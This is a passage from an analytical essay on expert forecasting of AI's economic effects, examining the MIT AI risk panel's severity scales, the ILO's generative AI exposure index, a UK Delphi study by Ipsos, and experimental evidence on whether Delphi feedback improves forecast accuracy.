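MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the project's summary for the public, suggests that problems of this kind may call for competition policy and labour protections as well as safeguards on AI models. The comments support this, but the panel did not rate either policy, and the fall from 18% to 11% does not measure what any policy would achieve. Average severity fell by a similar amount for all 24 risks, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale, so many panellists may have applied much the same discount to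 every risk. One panellist wondered how much cognitive bias contributed to round-number shifts of 5 or 10 points.

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

The financial threshold makes the economic results especially hard to interpret. The scale put a loss of $100 billion, about 0.3% of annual US GDP, in the same category as global economic collapse.

One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers on $100,000 a year were out of work for a year, they would lose $100 billion in pay, which would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. A million people is about 0.6% of the American labour force, and the US unemployment rate rose by slightly more than that between spring 2023 and summer 2024 without a general economic disaster. The objection is strong because the scale counted losses without subtracting gains, so a technology that cost some workers $100 billion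 and earned others $500 billion would still count as catastrophic.

Few panellists can have applied the threshold this literally. Anyone who did, and who thought workers worldwide would probably lose $100 billion in pay to AI by 2030, should have put more than half their points on catastrophe. The averages of 11% and 18% suggest that most panellists had something much worse in mind, but there is no way to tell how much worse.

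The scale also had a gap, because severe losses ended at $10 billion and catastrophic ones began at $100 billion. The panellist who wrote about software engineers asked where to put a loss between the two. Saeri and colleagues had originally set the catastrophic threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after six experts tested the questionnaire, partly because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

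A respondent who sees a 5% chance of losses above $100 billion and a 20% chance of losses between $10 billion and $100 billion could put the probability of catastrophe at either 5% or 25%, depending on which way they round. Saeri and colleagues decided against adding a sixth level because it would have made the questionnaire more demanding, but they could have closed the gap with five levels by extending "severe" to $100 billion.

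Panellists may also have counted losses over different periods. In comments on fraud and cyberattacks, the catastrophic threshold appears as $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Another panellist could reasonably have thought that a single event had to cost $100 billion. This ambiguity matters more for unemployment, where the harm builds up gradually and is easiest to express in money, than for weapons, where a panellist might think first of deaths.

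Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different types of harm may not be equivalent, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. One panellist's 18% for power centralization could therefore refer to permanent dictatorship and another's to a financial loss that most people would never notice.

### What counted as consensus

Panellists also rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, are to each risk, and how responsible each group is for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on these ratings as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. With 66 raters, that requires at least 60 people within one point of the median, including at least 40 exactly on it. The supplement gives the second threshold as 50%, which would require only 34 people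 on the median, and the paper does not explain the difference.

After the final round, 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" met the criterion, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". Saeri and colleagues conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. However, part of this difference comes from the arithmetic. If the median is 5 on a five-point scale, at least half of the answers must be 5, so the rating already meets or nearly meets the second condition. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee this, because the answers could be spread evenly from 1 to 5.

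Saeri and colleagues did not apply the criterion to severity because, they argued, such thresholds don't suit answers given as probability distributions. They are right that forcing each panellist to pick one level would have lost information. But the 11% chance of catastrophe is therefore an average, not a consensus figure. An interquartile range of the individual probabilities would have shown how closely panellists agreed on it.

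### Risk specialists as forecasters

Saeri and colleagues recognise that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Panellists also rated the risks closest to their own work, and they may consider those risks unusually serious.

One question partly checks the second problem, because it let all panellists, whatever their specialism, choose the risks that concerned them most, up to three of the 24. Power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%, and it had the fourth-highest average severity among the people who rated it. Its high position therefore doesn't depend on specialists alone. Inequality and unemployment was not among the five most common choices, although it was one of only five risks to stay above 10% with mitigations. Neither result helps with the first problem, because everyone on the panel works on AI risk.

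Saeri and colleagues also concede that they chose panellists for their knowledge of AI risk, not for a record of accurate forecasts, and that subject experts often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than proven forecasters do. As reassurance, they say the panel's figures are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This is very loose agreement, since 2% and 18% are within an order of magnitude of each other. The question they cite, from the forecasting site Metaculus, also has different thresholds: 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses.

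Panellists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. Even if the risks overlapped completely, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be at least 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk, which was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. If the risks were independent, the chance would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because the outcomes are probably correlated and the panel did not estimate a joint probability.

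Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. Two of the sources they cite are American guidelines on dam safety, where engineers can draw on records of past failures. The AI panel had no such record for most of its risks. The two economic risks averaged 11%, barely above the 10% threshold, and the researchers say that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it.

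The panel's accuracy will be difficult to check even after 2030, because AI's contribution to unemployment is as hard to observe as its contribution to productivity growth. The study also named nobody to decide whether AI had caused a given loss. One panellist raised the problem of attributing harm to AI during the study, asking whether harm meant the total damage or the difference from a world without AI.

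## Delphi work in official studies of AI and jobs: the ILO and the UK government

A panel can also help establish what AI can already do, and leave the forecast to others. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, used experts in this way for its 2025 estimate of how many jobs generative AI could affect. Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues published the estimate in ILO Working Paper 140, *Generative AI and Jobs*, a joint project with Poland's National Research Institute. They scored tasks from 0 (generative AI can't do the task) to 1 (it can do all of it).

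### One task from survey to index

Take the task of writing up the minutes of a meeting. The steps below are those of the study, but the scores are invented.

The researchers sampled 2,861 of the nearly 30,000 tasks in the Polish classification of occupations. They asked 1,640 workers from every major occupational group how far AI could automate these tasks, and collected 52,558 ratings, or about 32 per worker and 18 per task. For example, if 18 workers gave minute-writing an average rating of 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the average would be 0.07, so another 18 workers could easily have produced an average of 0.48 or 0.62.

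Workers know things about a task that outsiders miss. For example, much of the skill in writing minutes is deciding what to leave out. But some workers have never tried the latest software, and anyone who fears losing their job has a reason to rate their work as hard to automate.

The researchers therefore compared the workers' ratings with those of a smaller group of international experts, and held several rounds of discussions they call Delphi-style. For example, the experts might have rated writing minutes at 0.80 because they had seen software transcribe and summarise an hour's talk in seconds, then settled on 0.70 after hearing why the workers rated it lower. The repeated rounds and exchange of reasons resemble a Delphi study, but discussions are rarely anonymous, so senior colleagues may have swayed the others.

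The researchers also used AI models to settle differences between experts and workers. *ILO Working Paper*, a summary on a European University Institute website, describes the models as "impartial arbiters". That description is generous, because language models are trained on text by people who overrate or underrate AI, and these were used to judge what products like themselves can do. Using several models may not help much, because models trained on much the same text probably share many mistakes.

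The scores covered only a sample of Polish tasks, but a global index required scores for the tasks in the International Standard Classification of Occupations, which divides the world's jobs into 436 detailed occupations. The researchers collected the agreed scores in a repository and built an AI assistant that used them to predict the missing scores. For example, if the international description of a secretary's job includes recording meetings, the assistant could look up the score of 0.70 for minutes and predict, say, 0.72.

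Summaries of the study tend to obscure this step. People rated about a tenth of the nearly 30,000 tasks, but a reader of Harrington's *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs* might conclude that they rated all of them, because it mentions that total and more than 50,000 human assessments. The assistant's predictions are probably good for tasks that closely resemble a rated one and worse for the rest.

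The last step turns task scores into an index of occupations. The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* explains that the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of each occupation's task scores. The standard deviation measures how much the scores differ. Suppose one occupation has four tasks scored 0.7, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, and another has four scored 1.0, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3. Both means are 0.65, but the standard deviations are 0.05 and 0.30. AI could do a good part of every task in the first occupation, while in the second it could take over two tasks almost completely and leave a person with the other two.

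The researchers used both numbers to sort occupations into six categories, four of which they call exposed.

| Category | Average exposure | Differences between tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 (exposed) | Highest | Small |
| Gradient 3 (exposed) | Significant | Large |
| Gradient 2 (exposed) | Moderate | Large |
| Gradient 1 (exposed) | Low | Large |
| Minimal exposure | Low | Moderate |
| Not exposed | Low | Small |

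A general optimism or pessimism about AI among the experts would affect the index much more than a mistake about any single task. If a secretary's job had eight tasks and the experts raised only the score for meeting minutes, by 0.2, the average for secretaries would rise by 0.025. If they rated every task 0.1 higher than the workers did, and the researchers accepted this, the averages for all occupations would rise by about 0.1 and some occupations would move up a category.

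Task scores have an advantage over a forecast for 2036 because researchers can test them now. A researcher could give an AI system recordings of 50 meetings and ask the people who normally write the minutes to grade the results. Testing 2,861 tasks this way would be expensive, but 100 would probably be enough to show whether the workers' or the experts' scores were more accurate.

### What "one in four jobs" counts

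To estimate how many workers hold jobs in each category, the researchers applied the categories to labour force surveys from more than 140 countries. They found that about a quarter of the world's workers are in one of the four exposed gradients. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, a summary for a European Union website on digital skills, adds that only 3.3% of the world's workers are in the highest gradient, which is roughly one in eight of those exposed.

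The larger figure includes gradient 1, where average exposure is low and only some tasks have much potential for automation. It also counts everyone in an exposed occupation, including people whose own jobs involve few of the exposed tasks. It therefore does not show that AI could do a quarter of the world's work.

Women are more exposed than men because they hold more of the clerical jobs, which involve entering data, formatting documents and arranging schedules. Worldwide, 4.7% of women's jobs are in the highest gradient, compared with 2.4% of men's. In high-income countries, the share for women is 9.6%, nearly three times the share for men. In those countries, 34% of all jobs are in one of the four gradients, compared with 11% in low-income countries.

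The headline of UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) described exposure as a threat, though it also called transformation the real risk. The article is more careful, reporting that few jobs consist entirely of tasks that AI could automate, and that partial automation could still leave people with fewer responsibilities, stagnant wages and less security. It also includes the researchers' warning that low exposure doesn't mean low risk, because even a little automation could harm workers who have weak legal protection.

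### Why exposure is not a jobs forecast

The ILO describes its shares as an upper limit on the employment that generative AI could affect if everyone fully adopted it. In practice, poor electricity supply and broadband, a lack of skills and the cost of the technology slow adoption.

A forecaster who starts from exposure also needs to know how many firms will adopt the technology, how much labour it will save and how much the amount of work will grow. Porter's panel considered the last two. Suppose the staff in an office occupation spend 60% of their time on tasks that AI could help with. If half of all firms adopt it and save 30% of the labour on those tasks, a given amount of work needs 9% less labour (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3). If customers then order 10% more work, employment stays almost the same (0.91 × 1.10). But if exposure is the same and 90% of firms adopt AI and save 60%, a given amount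 of work needs 32% less labour, and employment falls by 26% even with the extra orders.

The 60% in this example is a share of working time, which the ILO's index doesn't measure. An occupation's score is the unweighted average of its tasks' scores, so a task that fills half the week counts as much as one that takes ten minutes.

The upper limit also applies only to the AI systems that the workers, experts and models based their scores on. If later systems can do tasks that scored 0.3 in 2025, the share of exposed jobs will rise. Anyone using the index for a ten-year forecast therefore has to predict how the scores will change, and could reasonably ask a Delphi panel for that prediction along with the figures for adoption, labour savings and demand.

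### The UK study and its single survey

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and a research programme at the culture ministry paid for a project on the skills people will need as AI spreads. Its 11 reports share the title *AI Skills for Life and Work*. One is the Delphi study by Clemence and colleagues at the research company Ipsos.

From February 2024, Ipsos interviewed 22 AI specialists for an hour each. They came from universities, technology companies, trade unions, banks, drug companies and other organisations. The researchers drew eight key issues from the interviews and sent the specialists a survey in April and May, which 18 of them answered. The survey asked how urgently each issue needed government action and how likely various developments were within ten years.

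Three results concern work directly:

- About three fifths of the experts, which would be 11 of the 18, considered it urgent for AI professionals to keep upgrading their skills.
- There was clear agreement that the skills AI professionals need will change a great deal within ten years.
- Opinion was divided on whether technical skills will become less relevant at work than non-technical ones such as critical thinking. Many thought this likely, because AI tools are becoming easier to use, while others expected the two kinds of skill to matter equally.

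The first figure comes from Wickett-Whyte, Tulasiewicz and colleagues (2026), whose report on what drives demand for AI skills brings together the project's findings. Their wording differs slightly from that of the survey, which asked about the need for policy intervention. An expert could believe that programmers must retrain quickly without thinking that the government should intervene. The sample is also tiny. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of AI experts, 11 out of 18 would be compatible with a true share between about 39% and 80%.

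In the interviews, the experts expected AI to automate some of the tasks of workers outside the AI industry but not to eliminate their jobs, at least in the near future. They expected more change for office workers than for manual or service workers, and the most for AI professionals themselves. One academic said that highly skilled programmers had already "automated themselves out of their own job". These findings include no estimate of job numbers, and the survey did not ask for one.

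The project used a model to forecast that jobs directly involving AI would rise from 158,000 in 2024 to 3.9 million in 2035, a 25-fold increase. The model combined data on job vacancies and patents with an existing projection of British employment. According to Bellamy, Douglas and colleagues (2026), who wrote the project's summary report, most of the increase would come from existing jobs that acquire AI duties. Wickett-Whyte and colleagues also give growth of only 12.4% for AI occupations over the same period in one scenario, which can't refer to the same quantity. The Delphi experts were not asked about these figures, though they would have been well placed to question them.

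### What is missing from the method

Ipsos collected ratings only once, in the survey, and used the results to write the report. The interviews produced no scores to compare. The experts never saw how the group had rated each issue and had no chance to revise their own ratings.

The study therefore lacks two of the method's defining features, controlled feedback and repeated rounds. It partly keeps the other two, anonymity and a statistical summary of the group's answers. The experts spoke to the researchers separately, the report quotes them only by sector, and an appendix charts the distribution of their ratings. The experts also received limited feedback, because the survey asked all of them about issues raised in individual interviews. Wickett-Whyte and colleagues call the design a "two-tier Delphi study", but "interviews followed by a survey" would be more accurate.

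The Delphi name matters because readers assume that a study using it follows the full method. AcademicJobs' *UK Government Unveils Delphi Study on Critical AI Skills* says the method behind the study involves "multiple rounds of anonymous expert feedback" and praises its "iterative approach". The article also lists the 3.9 million jobs among the findings, so a reader could easily believe that a panel of experts reached that figure over several rounds.

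The word "consensus" is similarly problematic. Clemence and colleagues use it repeatedly without setting a threshold for it. People's first answers, given before they have heard the opposing case, are also weaker evidence than answers they keep after hearing it.

A second rating round would have been most useful where views differed. The report predicts that demand for people who can write good prompts (instructions to an AI system) will grow in many workplaces. One expert from a professional services firm thought the skill was already "gradually withering away" because the systems were getting better at understanding ordinary requests. The two views imply different training budgets. If the other experts had read both arguments and then estimated what share of job advertisements would ask for prompting skills in 2030, the government would have had a forecast it could use for planning and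 check later.

They also disagreed about whether people need to learn to recognise AI-generated material. Some called this critical, while others considered it pointless because they thought the material would soon be indistinguishable from human work, and wanted laws requiring disclosure instead. The disagreement is partly about whether AI-generated material will remain recognisable and partly about who should be responsible for identifying it, and another round could have separated these questions.

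The study can still show which issues a varied group of specialists raised in early 2024, what reasons they gave, and where they disagreed. That was most of what Ipsos needed to choose topics for the rest of the project. For this purpose, 22 long interviews are arguably better than three rounds of tick-box questionnaires, but they are poor support for claims about how likely a development is.

### Twenty months to publication

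DSIT commissioned the research in summer 2023, and the work ran from November 2023 to March 2025, according to the project's web page, *AI Skills for Life and Work* (2026). The Delphi report came out on 28 January 2026. That was 23 months after the first interviews, 20 months after the survey closed and ten months after the whole project finished.

AI changed a great deal in that time. In May 2024, as the survey was ending, OpenAI released GPT-4o, which could hold a spoken conversation and interpret images. In September it released o1, which was trained to reason at length before answering and was much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming. During 2025 several companies launched coding agents, which can work through a software task by themselves, editing files and running tests. All of these systems came out after the experts discussed the future of programmers in early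 2024.

Some of their predictions were out of date by the time they were published. One expert said that people could still often spot AI-generated documents and images, but would no longer be able to "within a year, or less", a period that ended in early 2025. Wickett-Whyte and colleagues found that people at work mostly used AI for simple tasks such as summarising notes, and wrote that a move to complex tasks was probably "quite far in future". By the time this was published, programmers were already giving complex tasks to coding agents.

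Bellamy and colleagues admit that much has changed since the government commissioned the work, and say they concentrated on broader themes for that reason. This is a fair response for the advice that people should learn to check AI's output and protect their private information, which doesn't depend much on which model they use, but predictions about which tasks AI will take over depend heavily on the model.

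The delay also mattered less to officials than to the public. The researchers presented an early version of their findings at a workshop for government staff on 15 May 2024, just after the survey finished. Schools, employers and unions, which would have to provide much of the training, had to wait until 2026 for the findings.

Experts prepared the scenarios in the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* quickly to have them ready for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The report warns that they may have missed evidence or perspectives as a result, and that parts of the scenarios could soon be out of date. The Government Office for Science published another set of scenarios for 2030, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), in June 2026.

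Ipsos could have dealt with both the missing round and the delay by sending the 18 respondents their old ratings, the group's ratings and the main arguments on each side shortly before publication, and asking them to answer again. The questionnaire would have had to ask for reasons, because either the arguments or 20 months of new AI systems could have changed their answers. But the government would have published what its experts thought in 2026, and readers could have seen which of their views had stayed the same.

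## Experiments on whether feedback makes forecasts more accurate

A second round would have shown whether the Ipsos experts changed their minds, but not whether their new answers were more accurate. To test that, researchers need questions with answers they can check and another method to compare with the panel. The easiest alternative to run is the independent average, the mean or median of forecasts by people who never saw each other's answers. The most familiar is an ordinary meeting.

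In every Delphi study, panellists make their first forecasts before seeing any feedback, so the first-round median is an average of independent forecasts. If the final median is no closer to the truth than the first, the later rounds have not improved the forecast, even if the panellists agree more.

### Dalkey's experiments

Dalkey and several colleagues tested the method at RAND in 1968. They paid students, mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles, to estimate numbers that few people know but most can guess, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Most groups had between 11 and 30 members. Between rounds, the students saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers, and in most experiments they saw nothing else. The table shows the number of questions on which the group's median moved closer to the true answer and the number on which it moved further away.

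| Between two rounds | Closer | Same | Further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback, all 11 groups | 89 | 80 | 51 |
| A day to think again, no feedback | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Feedback, comparison group for that test | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Half an hour to think again, no feedback | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| The half-hour group, once it had feedback | 9 | 6 | 5 |

Feedback improved 64% of the medians that changed, and in each of the 11 groups at least as many medians improved as got worse. But it improved only 40% of all the medians, and Dalkey called the gain "not particularly impressive". Many of the first medians were already close to the truth, and most changes to a nearly correct median make it worse.

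Thinking again without feedback did not improve accuracy, which suggests that the group's answers gave people useful information. But these tests used only 20 questions each, and when the group that had waited a day received feedback, its medians improved on six questions and got worse on six.

The comparison with meetings was even smaller, with ten graduate students in two groups of five. For each of 20 questions, one group met face to face while the other answered in four anonymous rounds, and the groups swapped methods for half of the questions. The median anonymous answer was closer to the correct one on 13 questions, and the meeting's answer was closer on seven. If the methods were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in four.

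Dalkey found stronger support in a 1966 dissertation by Campbell, in which graduate students made short-term forecasts of 16 economic indices. The Delphi groups were more accurate than the groups that could talk freely on 13 indices and less accurate on two. When Campbell afterwards had the Delphi groups discuss some of the indices face to face, most of their forecasts got worse.

Sackman objected that neither researcher had tested meetings fairly. Dalkey had picked discussion leaders at random, while Campbell's meetings had no leaders and had to follow a timetable designed for questionnaires. Campbell also never checked whether extending each index's past trend would have been as accurate. Sackman also cited a 1970 experiment by Farquhar in which a face-to-face group consistently did much better than an anonymous one at a complex software estimate. Which method is more accurate seems to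 depend on the task and on how well someone runs the meeting.

### What the reviews found

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than averages of independent forecasts in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. Delphi groups also did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Rowe and Wright's 2001 principles for using Delphi in forecasting draw on the same review, so they don't add a second set of results.

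If Delphi and the independent average were equally good, a split as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about once in 80 times. The evidence that Delphi beats meetings is much weaker, because a split as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur by chance about once in five times. Counting studies also gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a large one, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study in which Delphi made no difference. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which appeared with the review, adds that few validation studies exist and that many of them leave out relevant conditions. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured ways of running a group.

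Woudenberg (1991) reviewed the earlier literature in *An evaluation of Delphi* and found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods of judgement. He concluded that panels reach consensus mainly because the statistical feedback puts pressure on panellists to conform. Sackman made the same criticism in 1974, arguing that panellists treat the median as the "correct" answer because they know the facilitator will report it as the best estimate. By the third or fourth round, even stubborn panellists may accept the median to avoid another questionnaire.

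Sackman compared this with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to drift. People who report the movement aloud in a group soon settle on a common distance, but their agreement is not evidence that the light moved that far.

The comparison shows that people can converge without learning anything, but conformity alone doesn't explain Dalkey's results, because the median moved, and more often towards the truth than away from it. If the students had only been conforming, they would have moved towards the median from both sides and left it where it was.

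Peter Goldschmidt (1975) argued in *Scientific Inquiry or Political Critique?* that critics should not confuse badly run Delphi studies with the method itself. That is fair, but defenders still have to show that well-run studies do better.

The strongest objection to this research is that so much of it used students and general-knowledge questions. Unlike an economist forecasting productivity, a student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has no theory to defend or reputation to lose, and the correct answer already exists rather than depending on future events. Dalkey reported that short-range predictions in other experiments had behaved much like answers to general-knowledge questions, but wanted more controlled tests to confirm this.

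Rowe, Wright and Bolger (1991), in *Delphi*, also argued that the typical laboratory study differs in important ways from the method its inventors conceived, partly because researchers did not control how much the panellists knew. If the experiments are too unlike real panels to be evidence against Delphi, they cannot be evidence for it either.

### Learning and conforming

Dalkey explained the improvement by dividing each group into "holdouts", who kept their first answer, and "swingers", who changed it. The holdouts' first answers tended to be more accurate, so when the swingers moved towards the rest of the group, the average moved towards the holdouts' answers.

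Suppose five panellists forecast annual productivity growth, which turns out to be 3.0%.

| What happens after feedback | Forecasts | Range, in points | Median | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, no feedback yet | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 1.5, 1.75, 2.0, 2.25, 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The top two hold firm and the others move halfway to 3.0 | 2.0, 2.25, 2.5, 2.5, 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

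The range halves in both cases, but the error halves only when the less accurate panellists learn from the more accurate ones. A facilitator who doesn't yet know the outcome would see the same level of agreement in both cases. When everyone moves to the median, the panel is arguably worse off, because its range no longer includes the true figure.

The mean can improve even when people move only towards the middle. Let xᵢ be a panellist's first forecast, m the mean of all n forecasts, and wᵢ the weight the panellist keeps on their own view, from 0 (adopts the mean) to 1 (holds firm). Then

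new mean − old mean = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − m)

If everyone keeps the same weight, the sum is zero and the mean doesn't change. If the top two panellists keep their forecasts and the other three move halfway to 2.0, the mean rises to 2.15, although the median stays at 2.0. The formula doesn't include the actual growth rate, so a change in the mean isn't necessarily an improvement. If growth had turned out to be 1.0%, the same revisions would have made the mean less accurate.

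Feedback helps if the people who hold firm are the ones who know most. In Dalkey's data, those who held firm often did know more, but how far students changed their answers depended much more on their distance from the median than on their distance from the correct answer. He concluded that the groups had converged more than their gain in accuracy justified. He proposed telling each person only their percentile within the group, so that they would know if their answer was unusual without having a number to copy.

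Later experiments differ in how often they find that feedback improves accuracy. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six questions about Swiss geography and crime. The students answered each question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between answers, they saw nothing for some questions, the group's average for others, and everybody's answers for the rest. Seeing other people's answers made the estimates less diverse without making the group as a whole more accurate. The correct answer often fell near the edge of the narrower range or outside it, and the students became more confident.

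In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) asked 1,360 people online, in groups of 40, to estimate quantities such as the calories in a dish. Participants then saw the average answer of the people they had been connected to, and could revise their own answer twice. The group's average became more accurate when everyone had the same number of connections, because the least accurate people revised the most. When one person was connected to everyone else, the average moved towards that person's answer, whether or not it was accurate.

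Both results can be right, because Lorenz and colleagues had only 12 groups and could have missed a modest improvement. Accurate people also may not be the stubborn ones on every topic. A Delphi panel that sees only the median resembles the equal network, since each answer counts once. The panel is closer to the lopsided network if the facilitator gives most of the space to one vivid argument, or if half the panel recognises a famous economist's phrasing.

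### Numbers alone or numbers with reasons

Dalkey found no sign that sharing reasons improves answers more than sharing medians, as it should if forecasts improve because people learn. Students whose answers fell outside the interquartile range wrote down their reasons, and the group read a summary before answering again. The group's medians improved no more than those of a comparison group that saw only numbers. In an earlier experiment, in which students also exchanged reasons, the answers were most accurate in the second round and then got worse, but the cause is unclear because there was no comparison group.

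These reasons came from people who knew little about the subject. Dalkey noted that participants had received no hard information, only more opinions. By contrast, a manager whose firm took three years to get any use out of an AI system can give economists a fact they lack.

Other experiments have found some benefit from giving reasons. In *An Experiment in Delphi Estimation in Marketing Decision Making*, Best (1974) found that a group that received reasons as well as averages was more accurate on one of two questions. In *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting techniques*, Rowe and Wright (1996) found that people who received reasons changed their forecasts less often than people who received only statistics, but their changes tended to be towards the truth. Judging the feedback by how much agreement it produced would therefore have favoured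 statistics, even though reasons led to better changes.

The experiment that Okoli and Pawlowski cite found no significant gain in accuracy, so the evidence on whether sharing reasons helps is mixed. Rowe, Wright and Bolger blame the thin feedback that participants usually get. They argue that anonymity removes some of the "process loss" of a meeting, such as people deferring to whoever talks most, but thin feedback also removes the "process gain", what people learn from each other by talking, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

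### Experts on AI who did not converge

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested what happens when people with settled opinions about AI exchange reasons at length. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts spent four months of 2022 forecasting threats to humanity. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants argued directly in teams, so this was not a Delphi study, but they had far more opportunity to persuade each other than a Delphi panel gets.

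In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that AI experts gave a median probability of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.38%. Neither group materially changed the other's forecasts. The researchers find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no outcome can prove them wrong for decades. In support of this explanation, they found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

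The same people overestimated others' long-range forecasts of AI risk. Simple statistical feedback could at least correct that mistake, even if it changed nobody's own forecast.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported another attempt, with a smaller group, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024). They brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate, who each spent 25 to 100 hours on the project. Neither side moved substantially towards the other. At the end, the concerned side gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

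Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events before 2030 would change the participants' minds. One of the best questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves and evade shutdown. Participants expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the two sides. The sides were much closer on a broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, with the sceptics putting the probability at 30% and the concerned side at 40%. Much of the disagreement was evidently about timing, which a single question about 2100 would not have revealed.

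This stubbornness also appears outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had run joint studies with their opponents reported that anyone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift and 41% said it was complicated.

These results weaken the claim that feedback always produces conformity. Students with no opinion about African telephones moved readily towards the median, but specialists with a public position on AI did not change their forecasts. The results also weaken the case for more rounds, since four months of argument did not move the specialists, and a facilitator hopes to change panellists' forecasts with two or three questionnaires. Members of an economic panel would probably respond to feedback more than the specialists but less than the students. They have firm views about productivity, but most will know little about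 some part of the question, such as how quickly insurers adopt software.

### What the tournament got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts. For four AI questions, the table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

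| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the people with the best forecasting records underestimated it most. A single surprise would prove little, because an event with a 10% probability should happen one time in ten. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence, but they are not independent, because the same advances in language models contributed to all of them.

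The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in 2024. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes and experts expected 0.60 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast. But it was no more accurate than an algorithm that extended the current trend, a comparison Sackman had complained was missing from Campbell's study. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur, which suits simple rules. Productivity also changes slowly in most decades, so a panel should get credit for insight only if it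 forecasts productivity more accurately than the historical trend does.

The check compares the median forecast with individual forecasts, not with the median of the same people's forecasts before the discussion. It therefore supports averaging but can't show whether the discussion helped. It also doesn't show whom to believe about the long run, because accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. Some questions due to resolve in 2030 are closer to economics, including those on labour force participation in OECD countries and the share of US GDP from software and information services.

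### Bias, disagreement and false precision

Costa and colleagues' complaint that Delphi is poorly suited to specific predictions could refer to several faults. The panel's central forecast may be biased, meaning too high or too low. Its members may disagree, which gives a wide range of forecasts, though a panel in complete agreement can still be badly biased. The published figure may also be falsely precise, suggesting more knowledge than anyone has.

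The most reliable effect of more rounds is to reduce disagreement, at least among people without fixed positions. This is an improvement if panellists had misread the question or lacked a fact that someone else could supply. Otherwise, the extra rounds remove some of the useful information in the range of answers. In Dalkey's first rounds, groups with widely scattered answers tended to have larger errors, so a reader could use the spread to judge the likely error. After feedback, the error was larger for any given spread, so a reader who judged it the same way would underestimate it.

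Rounds of feedback can reduce a bias only if somebody on the panel has better information and the others recognise it. The AI experts in the tournament had assigned higher probabilities to the rapid progress that followed, so the superforecasters would have been more accurate if they had moved towards the experts' forecasts. But the experts' probabilities were also too low, and feedback between the two groups would not have supplied information that both lacked. A more varied panel, or new data between rounds, would do more to reduce a shared bias.

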